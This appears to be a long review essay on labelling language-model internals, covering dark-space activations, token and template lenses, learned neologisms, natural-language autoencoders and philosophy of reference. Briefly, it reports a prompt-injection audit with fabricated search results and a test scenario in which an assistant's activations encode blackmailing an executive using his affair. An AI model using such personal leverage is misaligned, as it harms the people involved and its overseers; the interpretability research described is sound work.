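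| Questions | Qwen, unaltered | Qwen, control | Qwen, dark shuffle | Llama, unaltered | Llama, control | Llama, dark shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Cities | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sports | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Celebrities | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

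In Qwen3-8B, the dark shuffle greatly reduced the influence of the passage and left factual recall almost intact. The control had nearly the opposite effect. If the dark shuffle hurt questions with passages more only because they are much longer than questions without, the control should also have hurt them more.

The result is less clear in other conditions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect was in the same direction but much smaller. In layers 16 to 19 of Qwen3-8B, the dark shuffle lowered the NQ-Swap figure to 0.30, but the control lowered it too, to 0.61, and badly damaged factual recall. The effect grows steadily with the number of dark directions shuffled. In layers 20 to 23 of Qwen3-8B, shuffling only the weakest 32 reduced the NQ-Swap figure to 0.76, and shuffling the weakest 64 reduced it to 0.63.

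A simpler test used 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again. The researchers swapped dark components between different strings at the same positions. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy in copying the repeated half fell almost to zero at some depths, while the control left it largely intact. Accuracy again fell less in Llama-3.1-8B.

These results are consistent with Cancedda's measurements of the average prediction error on ordinary text. In the new experiments, this error also stayed close to normal in most layers. A model can lose much of its ability to copy without a large change in that average. The models also differ, since Cancedda studied only LLaMA-2.

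Kuleshova and colleagues also tracked a plausible answer that was neither in the passage nor in the model's memory. Under the dark shuffle, this answer and the remembered one gained probability almost equally, so the shuffle weakened the passage's influence without strengthening memory in particular.

When the researchers enlarged the dark component and shrank the rest of the vector, both models preferred the passage's answer more often. The opposite change made them prefer it less often. Both results are consistent with the dark component supporting the use of the passage. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gain peaked at a change of about 20% and then declined, possibly because larger changes produce vectors unlike any the model normally computes.

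The relative length of the dark component also helps detect answers that misrepresent a source. On one set of answers by Llama-2-7B, it scored 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The corresponding measure for a middle range of directions scored 0.50. Because this signal is a length, it has no token readout.

Dark components affect the logits if they are long enough. In the final layer of Qwen3-8B, the dark component is 77% as long as the full vector, and its contribution to the logits is 11% as long as the full logit vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures are 58% and 25%. Shuffling dark components in the last four layers damaged predictions directly, so Kuleshova and colleagues left those layers out of the main experiments. It is still unknown how the dark space in earlier layers helps a model use a passage, but Kuleshova and colleagues suggest that it might carry information that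 steers attention heads.

### Labels for functions

A signal that helps a model use a passage favours "Gyanendra of Nepal" after one text and "Herbert Croly" after another. No token describes this signal, yet later layers depend on it and it changes the output. The logit lens, because of how it is defined, barely detects dark components, and the averaging in the J-lens would dilute an effect that promotes a different word each time. The third premise of the anchoring argument is therefore doubtful here, and any label for the signal must come from something other than a list of tokens.

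One such label, "raises entropy", is unusually secure because anyone can calculate entropy from the output probabilities without knowing English. Entropy would stay the same if every token were renamed, or if the model's latent concepts were relabelled in a way that preserved its outputs. In this respect, the label has a firmer basis than "female", which depends on the meanings of words.

A change in entropy can be measured from a model's outputs, but calling it a change in "confidence" is the experimenters' interpretation. After "My favourite colour is", a model should spread its probability over many tokens because many continuations are good. It might do the same after a question about an obscure date because it has not learned the answer. The entropy could be equal in both cases, although most people would describe only the second as low confidence. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that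 they lack a precise definition of confidence and rely on rough substitutes, such as entropy.

The test with random tokens also requires no knowledge of meanings. A model copies correctly if it outputs the token that came next the first time, which one can check by comparing token numbers. "Use of context" is a broader description than copying. The dark component might contain the content of the passage, the position of each word or a signal that triggers copying by attention heads, and shuffling it among positions would disrupt all three. Kuleshova and colleagues arrived at their label because they chose to compare answers from a passage with answers from memory. They could have excluded some rival labels with further comparisons, as the third answer excluded a special role in suppressing stored facts.

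A signal's location doesn't determine its label either. In the middle layers, dark components help a model copy from its context, but some neurons that write to the dark space in the last layer, called entropy neurons, seem to do the opposite. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and replaced the activations of entropy neurons with their averages. They concluded that these neurons inhibit copying from the context, which gave the neurons a second functional label.

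The effect was small. When Phi-1.5 had answered a prompt neither from the context nor from memory, it switched to the copied answer in 2.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when the researchers altered the same number of other neurons. Llama-3-8B switched in 6.2% of such cases. When Phi-1.5 had answered from memory, it switched to the copied answer in only 0.4% of cases. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, the overall effect was not clearly larger than the effect of altering other sets of neurons.

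The two labels are compatible, since a neuron that evens out the probabilities takes some away from a copied answer that the model strongly favours. However, a change in confidence alone can't explain the switches in Llama-3-8B. Tighidet and colleagues always took the most probable token as the output, and changing only the length of that model's final vector multiplies every logit by the same factor, so the same token stays on top. The switches must come from the neurons' weak direct effects on individual logits, which act through the vector's direction. "Inhibition of copying" partly describes these effects, while "confidence regulation" describes what the neurons do through the vector's length.

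## Concepts that no single word names

A concept can strongly affect which word comes next without a matching token appearing in the readout. Some concepts have only a phrase, such as "prompt injection" (planting instructions in material that a model will read). Others have a token, such as "adjective", but it doesn't appear in the readout while the model uses the concept. People may have no expression for still others. These cases have different implications for the fourth premise of the anchoring argument, that a concept's relation to tokens settles its name.

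### Words and phrases made of several tokens

LLaMA-2 receives "princess" as "prin" and "cess", neither of which means a king's daughter. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) looked for the layer at which a model combines such pieces into a word. The researchers tested words that have no token of their own and single-token words that they split artificially. In most cases, they could decode the whole word from the vector at its last piece after three to five layers, though some words took as many as 15.

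In the first two layers, the last piece of a word attends more strongly to the tokens just before it than a single-token word does, and in the following layers it attends to them less strongly. This suggests that the model gathers the pieces early and then treats them as a unit. But for 23% of the multi-token words, the researchers never decoded the whole word from its last piece. The model may handle these words without a single vector for each, or the decoding method may have failed to find that vector.

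*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that as a multi-token word or name passes through the layers, its vector loses information about the individual tokens. The paper interprets this loss as the trace of a process that turns groups of tokens into units with their own meanings. It proposes that models develop an "implicit vocabulary" with entries such as "northeastern", "Neil Young" and "break a leg". Neither "break" nor "leg" would be a good label for a vector that represents wishing an actor luck. If the hypothesis is right, a model computes with some units that are not in its fixed vocabulary.

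The J-lens can show such units only in pieces. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an audit in which Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research and received fabricated results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them in its response. At a position inside the fabricated text, "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison" dominated the readout. A reader who knows the phrase "prompt injection" can join the two words, but nothing in the list pairs them. Someone who had never heard the phrase might connect "injection" with "poison" instead.

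The J-lens does not extend easily to longer expressions. If a model writes "blackmail" as "black" followed by "mail", the probability of the word is a product:

p(blackmail | x) = p(black | x) · p(mail | x, black)

The J-lens deals with the first factor, which would also rise if the model were about to write "blackbird". The second factor assumes that "black" is already in the text, so measuring an earlier vector's effect on it requires supplying that token first.

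Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a "template lens" from texts that lead up to a word. They listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages for each one. Each passage stopped just before the word would appear and never used it. They then ran the model over the passages and averaged the vectors at the final position. The template for word w is

t_w = (Σ + λI)^(−1) (μ_w − μ)

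where μ_w is the average vector for that word's passages, μ is the average for the other words, Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors, and λI is a small term that keeps the inversion stable.

The inverse covariance gives less weight to entries that vary a lot anyway. Suppose the vectors have two entries that vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1, and the average before "blackmail" differs from the overall average by (10, 3). Without λ, the template is (0.1, 3). The first entry differs more, but it varies so widely that a difference of 10 is weak evidence that "blackmail" comes next.

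Gurnee and colleagues used templates to find and change concepts that they could not find or change with the J-lens. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the answer to "German", and the reverse swap worked on a question about Beethoven. The J-lens vectors for the first pieces of the names, "tch" and "beeth", produced neither change. Gurnee and colleagues also tested both methods on 126 prompts, each with an unspoken intermediate word of one to four tokens. The J-lens recovered far fewer of the longer words, while the template lens did about equally well at every length.

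So a concept that has a phrase but no token can still get its label from the output, through a sequence of tokens, but this link is less exact than for single tokens. At the final layer, where W_U gives every token's exact score, the template lens ranked the next word among its top ten only 67% of the time, even when the word was on its list. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips to the final answer in early layers. A few words also came up repeatedly in unrelated texts until the researchers removed them from the list.

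Listing every phrase in advance is impossible, since the 201,088 tokens of OpenAI's open models form about 40 billion pairs alone. For longer phrases, Gurnee and colleagues trained two further models on top of Claude Haiku 4.5. One learned to convert any phrase into a vector like those of the template lens, and the researchers then froze it. The other, the "oracle", receives an activation and proposes phrases. Training rewards the oracle when a non-negative combination of the phrases' vectors comes close to the activation.

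In one scenario, an AI assistant reads emails that reveal an executive's affair. The oracle's phrases at a harmless word in an email's sign-off included "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him". The second phrase makes clear whom the leverage is over, which a list containing "leverage" and "him" would not. On average, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance after adjusting for the covariance.

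When a lens scores phrases, we need evidence that the scores depend on the activation and not just on the phrases. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) builds a direction for each candidate phrase from the phrase's text alone and includes two checks. The first tests whether the direction still identifies the concept it came from on held-out concepts. The second swaps in a different activation but keeps the same candidate phrases. If the ranking stayed the same, it would reflect the candidates rather than the model's state.

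### Properties that a model uses without naming them

To write "The decision was unacceptable", a model must first represent in some form that an adjective fits after "was". Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the word "adjective" plays any part in this. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a short passage that called for an adjective next, preceded by a question asking either for the next word or for its part of speech. They then searched the J-lens readout at every token of the passage for the word "adjective".

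With the first question, which asked for the next word, the model correctly continued with "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readouts. With the second, adjective-related words appeared at three positions in the passage, and the model answered "adjective". A passage set in the past gave the same pattern for the word "past". So did four more passages, which tested British spelling, register, grammatical number and tone. In these four, the concept's name occasionally appeared with the next-word question too. Because the passage was identical in both conditions, the difference must come from the question.

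Six passages are a small sample, but an experiment on counting characters also tested whether the model needs a concept's name to use the concept. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with regular line breaks, it broke the lines at about the right column, and no numbers appeared in the readout. Swapping the J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the break. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 46. Numbers then appeared in the readout at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. Eleven such passages gave similar results.

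The name can also appear in the readout without the property. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, "python" rose in the readout by several standard deviations. A linear probe for Python code, from which they had removed the J-space component, hardly moved, whereas real Python code moved such probes by three to six standard deviations. Conversely, a real past-tense sentence moved the probe for tense by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the readout.

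This makes it harder to get labels from the J-lens, but the property is still related to tokens. A vector that leads the model to write an adjective presumably makes "unacceptable", "wrong" and other adjectives more likely. A reader could name the vector after what those words have in common, as with "female". Gurnee and colleagues searched only for the property's name, so their result does not rule out readouts full of adjectives. The label would then depend on tokens that are examples of the property instead of the word for it.

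Many other properties may have no such list. Gurnee and colleagues examined the features that sparse autoencoders extract from Sonnet 4.5, including a million from one middle layer. For each feature, they computed a J-lens score for every token and measured how sharply the scores peaked, using the excess kurtosis

κ = (average of z⁴) − 3

where z is a token's distance from the average score, in standard deviations. Scores with a bell-shaped distribution give 0. If one token in 100 scored 1 and the rest scored 0, κ would be about 95, because the fourth power gives so much weight to the exception.

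One feature, which an automated system labelled "numeric constraints and ranges", had a κ of 20.9, higher than about 99.9% of features. Its top tokens were forms of "limit" in several languages, but it activated on text such as "strictly positive", where the model was not about to write "limit". Features for the loop variable in a counting-down loop (κ = 0.3) and the first digit of a page range in an academic citation (κ = 0.5) were at the low end, and their top tokens had nothing to do with their apparent functions.

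Most features resembled these last two. Excluding features that simply predict the next token, no more than about 15% had a clear peak at any layer. Gurnee and colleagues describe the features at the low end as mainly syntactic or bookkeeping features. People label these features from the passages that activate them, not from their effect on the output. "First digit of a page range" is a clear English description, but nothing in the token readout suggests it.

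The 15% figure depends on the method as well as the model. A feature for a multi-token concept, or for an abstract one that slightly raises the scores of hundreds of tokens, could also have a low κ. Autoencoders also divide the model's vectors imperfectly, so one feature may mix a nameable part with one that isn't. Gurnee and colleagues found one sign that the J-lens misses nameable content. In some layers, the next MLP amplified the most sharply peaked features even more than it amplified J-lens vectors. They suspect these features match the model's own directions more closely because the features don't have to correspond to single tokens.

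### The argument for new words

The properties discussed so far can be described in English, even if the model's readouts don't supply the descriptions. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that this will not always be so. Their premise is that people and machines form different concepts. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo made a surprising 37th move and went on to win. If a general pattern on the board led to that move, people have yet to understand it. Researchers have extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, which suggests that people can learn at least some machine concepts.

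Hewitt and colleagues propose new words, or neologisms, for concepts that no single word names. A word like "doomscroll" replaces a sentence of explanation, and it combines with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat". New words might also keep researchers from labelling a model's concepts as the human ones they hope to find. OpenAI called a unit in one of its networks a "sentiment neuron" because its activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A new name for the network's version of sentiment would remind researchers that it may differ from the human one in ways they haven't found.

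One objection is that English already has the necessary words and a long enough description can express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues grant that a description may always be possible, "albeit a potentially long and cumbersome one", but reply that people can't communicate well if they must repeat it every time. Their argument for new words is therefore about convenience rather than the limits of language. A fixed vocabulary could then still express any label, since tokens can form texts of any length, but a ranked list of single tokens would not be such a text.

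Another objection is that machine and human concepts will converge as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that systems with superhuman abilities are likely to widen the gap. Their best examples are game programs, which output moves instead of words and learn by playing. These programs make it plausible that machines can form concepts unknown to people. They are weaker evidence about language models, which learn mostly from human writing.

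### Teaching a frozen model a new word

In October 2025, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested new words on Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a token to the input vocabulary and trained only its embedding. Each training prompt was an ordinary question followed by "Give me a ___ answer", with the new token in the blank. A stronger language model had written responses with the desired property, such as being one sentence long. Training made those responses more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to the model's usual responses.

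The researchers tested seven properties on 100 new questions each and measured how much of the gap to the training examples the new word closed:

gap closed = (score with the new word − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score)

Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, shortening Gemma's answers to about two sentences.

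They then asked Gemma what the new word meant, although its training had included no definitions. In some prompts they asked for synonyms. In others they asked twelve open questions, such as what characterises answers of this kind, and used Gemini-2.5-Flash to condense Gemma's replies into one long description. To check these "self-verbalizations", Hewitt and colleagues replaced the new word in the prompt with the synonym or description and measured the gap again, a method they call plug-in evaluation.

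| Target property | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
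| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

On average, a paragraph of ordinary English did nearly as well as the new word, and a single English word did much worse. This supports the concession that a long description can replace a missing word, and shows how much a one-word label can lose.

But a description can score well without being accurate. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a randomly chosen word, random characters or a refusal to engage. It closed 127% of the gap because the answers were rated on how wrong they were, and gibberish can earn a high rating. A reader of the description would not learn that the training examples were simply incorrect answers. Hewitt and colleagues also suspect that the description for "like" worked partly by example. Gemma may have used "like" more often in its replies to the questionnaire, and Gemini may have copied this usage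 without describing it.

The new tokens have an embedding but no unembedding, so Gemma can take them as input but still assigns probabilities only to the original vocabulary. A token readout therefore cannot include a new token, and a lens would have to describe the new token's vector in original tokens.

The experiments also don't show that a new word can capture a concept people couldn't otherwise express. The researchers obtained their training examples by asking a language model in English for short, flattering or wrong answers. They took the more complex properties from AxBench, a published benchmark, and these also came with English descriptions, such as "words related to sensory experiences and physical interactions".

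The closest thing to a machine concept was a new word for responses to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference response. This property can be defined in a sentence, but the definition doesn't identify what such responses have in common. The new word conveyed something that five examples did not, since Gemma produced responses with the property 67% of the time when prompted with the word and 28% of the time when prompted with the examples.

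Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, ran an independent test on Mistral 7B. They trained one new word for answers of under 50 words and another for answers suited to schoolchildren. The first word closed 95.5% of the gap and the second closed 69.2%. Giving the model the English instructions that had produced the training data closed 94.8% and 85.7%, so for these concepts a new word had little or no advantage.

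Unlike Gemma, this model could also write the new tokens. When asked to describe the word for child-friendly answers, it sometimes produced strings such as "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". It defined the second as making things simple and easy to understand. The researchers guess that these strings were failed attempts to write the new token, because the model had hardly ever seen it in a response.

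### "Lack" and other machine-only synonyms

In an informal trial, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a new word it had learned for single-sentence answers. The list included "absence", "no" and "lack". When they used the prompt "Give me a lack answer", Gemma's average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closed about 65% of the gap to the length of the training examples. When the prompt asked for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and then wrote "Repeat." The word "lack" also shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4.

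Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that affects a model the same way as another expression but seems to people to have an unrelated meaning. They say it shares no word pieces with any synonym they know of, such as "laconic". Hardly anyone would predict that "lack" shortens answers so much, though in hindsight a reader might connect it with an answer that lacks detail. The word has this effect on Gemini too, so the effect doesn't depend on the particular embedding trained for Gemma. But both models come from Google, so they may have learned the association from similar data.

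Odd words other than "lack" can evidently shorten Gemma's answers quite often too, but not every odd word does. In the larger experiment, "Give me a text answer" closed 60% of the gap to single-sentence answers and "Give me a declaration answer" closed 51%, while "record" had no effect.

Some of the other synonyms may describe the word that training started from rather than the trained behaviour. Each new embedding began as a copy of an existing word's embedding. For short answers that word was "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. For both flattery and frequent use of "like" it was "single". Gemma's synonyms included "unique" and "unrivaled" for flattery, and "solitary", "lone" and "isolated" for frequent use of "like". Even so, asking for a "precise" answer closed 48% of the gap to short answers, so a synonym can have the right effect even if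 it reflects the starting word.

Readable labels can fail the same test. For long answers, Gemma suggested "lengthy" and "detailed", which any reader would accept. "Lengthy" closed 13% of the gap, and "detailed" made answers slightly shorter. To count as the name of a concept, a word has to both inform a person and have the intended effect on the model, and it can do either without the other.

### Descriptions in free text

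Other methods train a language model to describe activations in sentences instead of listing words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained "oracle" models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In their main illustration, the other model has been fine-tuned to play Taboo, where it helps the user guess a secret word, "tree", without saying it. From the activations, the oracle identifies both the word and the aim of the game. A lens might list "tree", but a list of words could not express that the model is avoiding it.

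An oracle's answers may be correct without describing the model's state. Standard training includes predicting the text before or after an activation, which teaches the oracle to recover text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle can then reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that. Suppose the text is "She took her insulin before dinner" and the question is whether the model represents the woman as diabetic. The oracle could recover the sentence and draw the conclusion itself, even if the model had not. This doubt applies even to the Taboo example if the text contains good hints.

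*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that reading activations can beat reading the transcript only where the activations hold information that the input doesn't. Secrets a model learns through fine-tuning meet this condition if the text doesn't reveal them.

The natural-language autoencoder in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) consists of two models. The verbalizer describes an activation in English, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to make the recovered activation as close as possible to the original. This provides a built-in check on the descriptions, because an empty or generic one would give the reconstructor little information about the activation and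 so would score badly.

This check measures whether the description carries information, not whether its words have their usual meanings. If the verbalizer wrote "ant" for every spider and "spider" for every ant, and the reconstructor had learned the same swap, the score would be unchanged. Output-preserving relabelling is therefore also possible within the pair of models that is supposed to supply the labels.

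The words stay tied to English mainly because of where training starts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how both models first learn from activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested an autoencoder that began from implausible descriptions instead. After training, an AI judge rated only 0.7% of its claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% for the original. Training for reconstruction evidently doesn't produce sensible English by itself, and even the original's figure was low.

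Gurnee and colleagues' oracle lens reduces this risk by freezing its reconstructor, so the reconstructor cannot adapt to a private code. Freezing it also makes the reconstruction much less accurate.

Other tests check the descriptions against facts that the experimenters know. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used English essays by writers with nine different native languages. Qwen3-8B had to identify properties such as the writer's native language, either from the text itself or from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations. It was more accurate with the descriptions in almost all of the 32 ways the question was asked. Reconstructing the text can't explain this, since the text itself was less helpful. However, the verbalizer could have recognised the writer's background through its own processing, and a correct description doesn't establish that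 Qwen3-8B uses the information.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described vectors composed by arithmetic, like "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions mostly named the target of the analogy and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. This is useful evidence against text recovery, because no text had produced the composed vector. But in all these studies, the experimenters could state the right answer in English beforehand. A correct description of a secret word, a native language or an analogy shows that free text can express familiar concepts. Checking a description of a concept that people don't yet have is much harder, because nobody could state the right answer.

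Part of the confabulation may come from the reconstruction score. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that descriptions with different content can lead to the same reconstructed vector. For example, one description of an activation with a single entry might narrow it down to −1 or 1, with equal chances, while another might leave a bell-shaped distribution centered on 0 with a variance of 1. In both cases the best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so both descriptions get the same reward, although the first is more specific about which activations are possible.

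Flow-NLA instead rewards a description for how well it predicts the whole range of activations compatible with it. In tests on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, it kept the gains in usefulness of ordinary training, but confabulations and writing defects increased less as training went on.

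## Whether the tokens themselves have fixed meanings

Every label so far has depended on someone reading tokens as English words, but the model receives only token numbers. The label "female" fits a direction that raises "queen", "lady" and "woman" only if the model uses those tokens roughly as English speakers use the words. The first premise of the anchoring argument is that the model uses tokens this way.

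### The lookup table

A language model uses a token's number only to pick out a row in each of two matrices, the embedding matrix E for input and the unembedding matrix W_U for output. Suppose someone renumbers the vocabulary, so that token i becomes token π(i), and moves the rows of both matrices to match:

E′[π(i)] = E[i] and W_U′[π(i)] = W_U[i]

The renumbered model looks up the same embeddings for any text, so its residual stream is the same at every layer. The context embedding f(x) is also the same, and therefore

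p′(π(y) | π(x)) = p(y | x)

for every token y and text x. The numbers themselves have no effect. Training doesn't attach meaning to them either. Each row starts from random values of the same kind, so a training text with renumbered tokens would be just as likely to produce the renumbered model.

The words come from a lookup table in the tokenizer, outside the network. In the three-token model for "Long live the", the table could change while the weights stayed the same.

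| Unembedding | Probability | Old number | New number | Word, if the table matches the numbers | Word, if the table swaps "king" and "queen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 67% | 0 | 2 | king | queen |
| (2, 3) | 9% | 1 | 0 | queen | king |
| (2, 2) | 24% | 2 | 1 | King | King |

With the swapped table, the direction that looked like "female" has "king" at the top of its readout. English speakers would notice the swap, because the model would also treat their "queen" as "king" and answer questions about the wrong person. They wouldn't notice if everyone had always used the two words the other way round. In his permutation argument, the philosopher Hilary Putnam similarly reassigned what words refer to without changing which sentences are true.

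The same reasoning applies to directions, as the random strings of Marconato and colleagues illustrate. In principle, the step from "1fv0sywi" to "eq2op3te" could be parallel to the step from "tqsqil2h" to "khdo5zof", just as the step from "easy" to "easiest" can be parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". This only requires the log-odds of the two pairs to stay proportional, whether or not the strings mean anything.

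The condition is still demanding, since four strings scattered at random through the training text would be unlikely to be used enough like adjectives to meet it. But if someone replaced the four adjectives with the four strings throughout the text, the strings would meet it exactly as well as the adjectives had. Marconato and colleagues suspect that the pattern in real words reflects regularities in human writing. If so, the parallel directions are evidence about how people use certain strings, and the name "superlative" comes from a reader who knows English.

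### What could connect a token to the world

The lookup table shows that the meaning of a model's words would have to come from how people or the model use them. It doesn't show that the words are meaningless, since ink on paper has no built-in meaning either. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning". In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) describe Bender and Koller's example of an octopus that learns to use words correctly by eavesdropping on two people on land. In this example, knowing which words accompany "coconut" doesn't help the octopus pick out a coconut from other objects.

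On this view, a readout whose top token is "coconut" supports the label "raises the word 'coconut'" but not the claim that the model represents a kind of fruit.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that a model's inputs are "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of referential use". In their example, Luke reads a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete, and repeats it to a friend. Luke's only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, but Luke has still said something false about Peano, so his use of "Peano" refers to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in sand would not be referring to anyone.

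Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to history. Luke belongs to a speech community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano, and the ants don't. A language model trained on the same sentence might inherit the reference as Luke does. They leave open whether a model belongs to a speech community, and add that it might belong to many at once, which would make its reference less determinate than a person's.

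Even if tokens inherit reference, it may not carry over to a latent label. Many people cannot tell elms from beeches, yet their word "beech" refers to beeches because they rely on a community that includes experts. A model could likewise have nearly identical vectors for "elm" and "beech", even though the tokens refer to different trees. The readout of a direction would then list both tokens, and the history of the words could not determine which tree the direction represents, if it represents either.

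Cappelen and Dever go further in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), holding that reference depends on external relations to the world, so looking for it in a system's internal computation is "just wrong-headed". *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that history is not enough to explain how a model works. Human use of language can affect an output only through the training data, the parameters and the hidden vectors. Interpretability experiments can test which of the relations inherited from that use have become stable structures that affect the output. Labels for latent concepts need such evidence even if history settles what the tokens refer to.

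### Whether inherited meaning requires an intention

The main objection to inheritance is that people can pass on a word without passing on its reference. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) cite the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. The name traces back to the emperor, but the owner's use of it refers to the aardvark because the owner doesn't intend to use it as others do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models can't have the required intentions, so their outputs have only "ersatz" meaning, which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text.

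Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate this objection. They argue that the necessary intention must be slight and implicit, because children refer successfully without being able to explain what a speech community is. They claim only that nobody has shown that models can't have this intention, not that models do have it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue against such intentions partly on the grounds that a model stores the likelihood that tokens occur together. That account looks incomplete, because in the experiments on intermediate layers, swapping "France" for "China" changed several kinds of answer at once. This is some evidence of an organised concept, but not of an intention to refer to a country.

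Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that if a model writes "A bat is stuck in the window", there is no fact about whether the ambiguous word "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment. The token has one unembedding for both meanings, but lower-ranked tokens in a readout can still distinguish them. "Wings" and "cave" would suggest the animal, and "cricket" and "ball" the equipment. The label of a direction can therefore be more specific than its top token.

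Another proposal, from Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), does not rely on intentions. It compares a model to a photocopier, whose copies are meaningful because the original was. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an imaginary language, English\*, that has the syntax of English but very different meanings. If the training text were in English\*, with the same statistics, the model would plausibly learn the same weights and produce the same outputs. They conclude that the model responds to statistical patterns that accompany meaning rather than to meaning itself.

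Philosophers who think a word's reference depends on its history can accept the example and reject that conclusion. In Putnam's Twin Earth case, which Mandelkern and Linzen use, "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to a different liquid, XYZ, on a planet that looks the same. Speakers who know no chemistry use the word in the same way on both planets. Two words can therefore be used identically and refer to different things without either being meaningless.

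Both sides' examples imply a limit on the anchoring argument. If English and English\* would lead to the same weights, researchers can't determine which language a model's tokens belong to by measuring its vectors. They instead rely on knowing who wrote the training text, which is information from outside the model.

### Meaning as a word's role

Piantadosi and Hill question whether meaning requires reference. "Justice" has no object to point to, and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one. Even "postage stamp" could cover stamps made of glass or stamps too small to see. Something is a postage stamp because of its role in a set of related ideas, including payment, letters and delivery. In their view, a model that has learned these relations has learned part of the word's meaning. Reference is another part, which only some words have.

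This theory suits latent labels better than the historical one because it applies directly to internal states. "Postage stamp" would be the right label for a direction if the direction related to the model's other representations much as the human concept of a postage stamp relates to other human concepts. But tokens would then no longer be fixed points, because the meaning of "queen" in the model would depend on the same network of relations that we hoped to label with it.

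Someone has to interpret a few words from outside the network. *Language Models Model Language* (2025), which defends a relational view of meaning, cites the linguist Mańczak for a similar point about dictionaries. A dictionary can define most words using other words, but it must treat a few as self-evident to avoid circular definitions.

The same relations can also fit more than one subject. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of the truth table for "and", which makes "A and B" true only when both parts are true. The same table describes an electrical device that gives a high voltage only when both inputs are high, so the table alone doesn't determine whether it is about truth or voltage. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue more generally that mappings between a set of vectors and some part of the world are easy to find, so a match in structure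 is not enough to make the vectors refer to it.

Suppose, for example, that a model represents only which compass directions are opposites and which are neighbours. There are eight ways to match "north", "east", "south" and "west" to up, right, down and left that preserve these relations, since there are four rotations and each has a mirror image. Fixing "north" as up leaves two of the eight, and also fixing "east" as right leaves one.

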